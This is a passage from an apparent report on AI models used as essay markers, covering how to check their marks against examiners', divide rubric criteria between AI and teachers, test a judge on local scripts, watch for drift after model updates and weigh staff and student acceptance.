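|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 76 | 76 | 64.8 | 11.2 | Yes |
| Poor | 44 | 44 | 55.2 | 11.2 | Yes |
| Good | 72 | 60 | 63.6 | 3.6 | No |

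The examiner marked the excellent and poor essays correctly, but the checker flags both. It doesn't flag the good essay, which the examiner marked 12 marks too low, so it did not get a First. A judge like this would mostly flag the best and worst work, and examiners would soon learn to ignore the flags.

The exam board can reduce this problem by comparing each AI mark with the mark the judge normally gives to work with the same human mark. The judge normally gives 64.8 to work that examiners mark at 76, so the excellent essay no longer looks suspicious. It normally gives 60 to work that examiners mark at 60, so its 63.6 for the good essay stands out slightly. That difference of 3.6 marks would be unremarkable if the AI's marks for equally good essays had a standard deviation of 4. The method can't detect a fault that all the examiners share, because it uses their marks to define what is normal.

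A second AI model is a poor choice for checking the first, because it will probably share the same compression.

### Dividing the rubric between machine and expert

An exam board can also divide the marking of a single script between AI and human judges, criterion by criterion. A practical test for each criterion is whether a careful stranger could judge it using only the text and the material in the prompt. The table applies this test to an invented assignment in which 15-year-olds write a report on a local flood for residents.

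| Criterion | Could a stranger settle it? | Who should judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses at least two sources of data | Yes | AI, with spot checks |
| Quotes the rainfall figures correctly | Yes, with the data sheet | AI, with the data sheet in the prompt |
| Covers the causes studied in class | Only with the teacher's list | AI checks the list, and the teacher looks for good points outside it |
| Explains convincingly why one street flooded worst | Partly | Teacher |
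| Gives advice that residents could follow | No | Teacher |

The third criterion is an example of how a teacher can move some of the work to an AI judge. A list helps AI judges detect omissions, so writing one may be worth the effort for a large class.

AI and human markers can disagree even on criteria that seem easy to check from the page. In New Zealand, "accuracy" covers grammar, spelling and punctuation, yet it was the criterion on which the AI and human markers agreed least, with a QWK of 0.65 to 0.71 across the four tasks in 2026, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for the other criteria. Most of the disagreements were over whether a script deserved a 2 or a 3. Even when the mistakes are clear, deciding how many turn a 3 into a 2 takes judgement, and the AI and human markers seem to have set that threshold differently. An exam board could have the AI list the errors and an examiner choose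 the level.

An AI judge may also fail to score criteria separately. The correlations between content, language and structure were 0.61 to 0.63 in the human marks and 0.90 to 0.93 in the AI marks, so the model was giving nearly the same score three times. If a board took the language mark from such a model and the content mark from an examiner, students with good ideas could receive credit for them twice, which Williamson lists as a risk of dividing criteria this way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that asking for each score in a separate request halved this overlap between criteria.

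### Testing a judge before using it

Corsi and colleagues conclude that even a rigorous test of an AI judge elsewhere does not justify using it locally, so a university or exam board considering one has to test it on the institution's own work.

The test needs a sample of scripts that experts mark without seeing the AI's marks, ideally with two experts marking each script independently. Most of the sample should be random so that it represents the whole year group, but a random sample will contain few very good or very bad scripts. OpRaise had this problem when it set aside a fifth of its essays for choosing prompts. All five of Cambridge's Third-class essays were in the other four-fifths, so the researchers chose their prompts without any examples of Cambridge's weakest work.

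The board should include extra scripts from both ends of the scale in its sample and then weight the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scripts are extreme, and experts mark all 50 plus 150 of the other 950. If the AI is seriously wrong on 20 of the extreme scripts and 15 of the ordinary ones, the sample's error rate is 35/200, or 17.5%. But extreme scripts are only 5% of the 1,000, so the true rate is about 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10%, or 11.5%. The board should report the 40% error rate on extreme scripts separately, because the overall figure doesn't show it.

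Results by criterion and by group can reveal other hidden faults. Dong and Darr found no substantial differences between groups in New Zealand. But in all four tasks, students with more socio-economic barriers scored further behind those with fewer barriers when the AI marked than when humans did. The gap was wider by 0.02 to 0.06 marks on the four-point scale. A difference that small would rarely change a result, but its consistency is a reason to keep monitoring it and to compare students with the same human mark.

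The board then has to repeat the test whenever the model changes, which can happen without warning. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within the same family of models shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and another model became unavailable halfway through the study. The researchers recommend fixing the model version where possible and regularly re-marking the same set of essays. A set of just 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts they examined. Such a small set can work because the essays stay the same, so a change in their average score must come from the judge. However, it is too small to show whether weak scripts or a particular group now fare worse.

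If an AI judge is consistently harsh or lenient, its marks can be adjusted using essays that already have trusted human marks. A sample of 30 to 100 such essays was enough to remove most of the error that this adjustment can correct. Averaging several AI marks for each essay did not improve accuracy.

### What staff and students will accept

OpRaise considers three ways a university might adopt AI. In the first, AI and a person mark work independently, and large differences lead to a review. In the second, AI assists the marker, for example by picking out difficult cases or expanding short comments into fuller feedback. In the third, AI marks everything and people review some of it, which OpRaise considers acceptable only if the systems improve. Its advisory board wanted people to keep the final say in every case.

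OpRaise also says that the models chose degree classes too inaccurately for any of these uses. That may be too strict for the first use. A checker can get some classes wrong and still be useful if its flags find enough real errors to justify the extra marking. OpRaise's data can't show whether the flags would find enough, because there was no second human mark to reveal the examiners' errors.

The project held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. Participants tolerated differences between human markers, and sometimes welcomed them, but were less forgiving of inconsistency in AI. Many valued knowing that a lecturer had read and thought about their work, which a more accurate model would not provide. Trust was already low, and some staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs. A few participants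 thought that calling the system "a specialised marking tool" instead of AI might inspire more confidence, but this could reduce confidence if students later found out that the tool was AI.

Twenty-five people from psychology departments can't represent students or staff in general, and they were mostly reacting to a hypothetical situation. But their worry about jobs points to a practical problem. Williamson notes that many examiners are practising teachers who take what they learn from marking back to the classroom, and that an exam system with fewer examiners would be more vulnerable if the AI failed. OpRaise adds that once a university has moved its staff and money elsewhere, it may struggle to collect the human marks it needs to test the AI, or to return to human marking.
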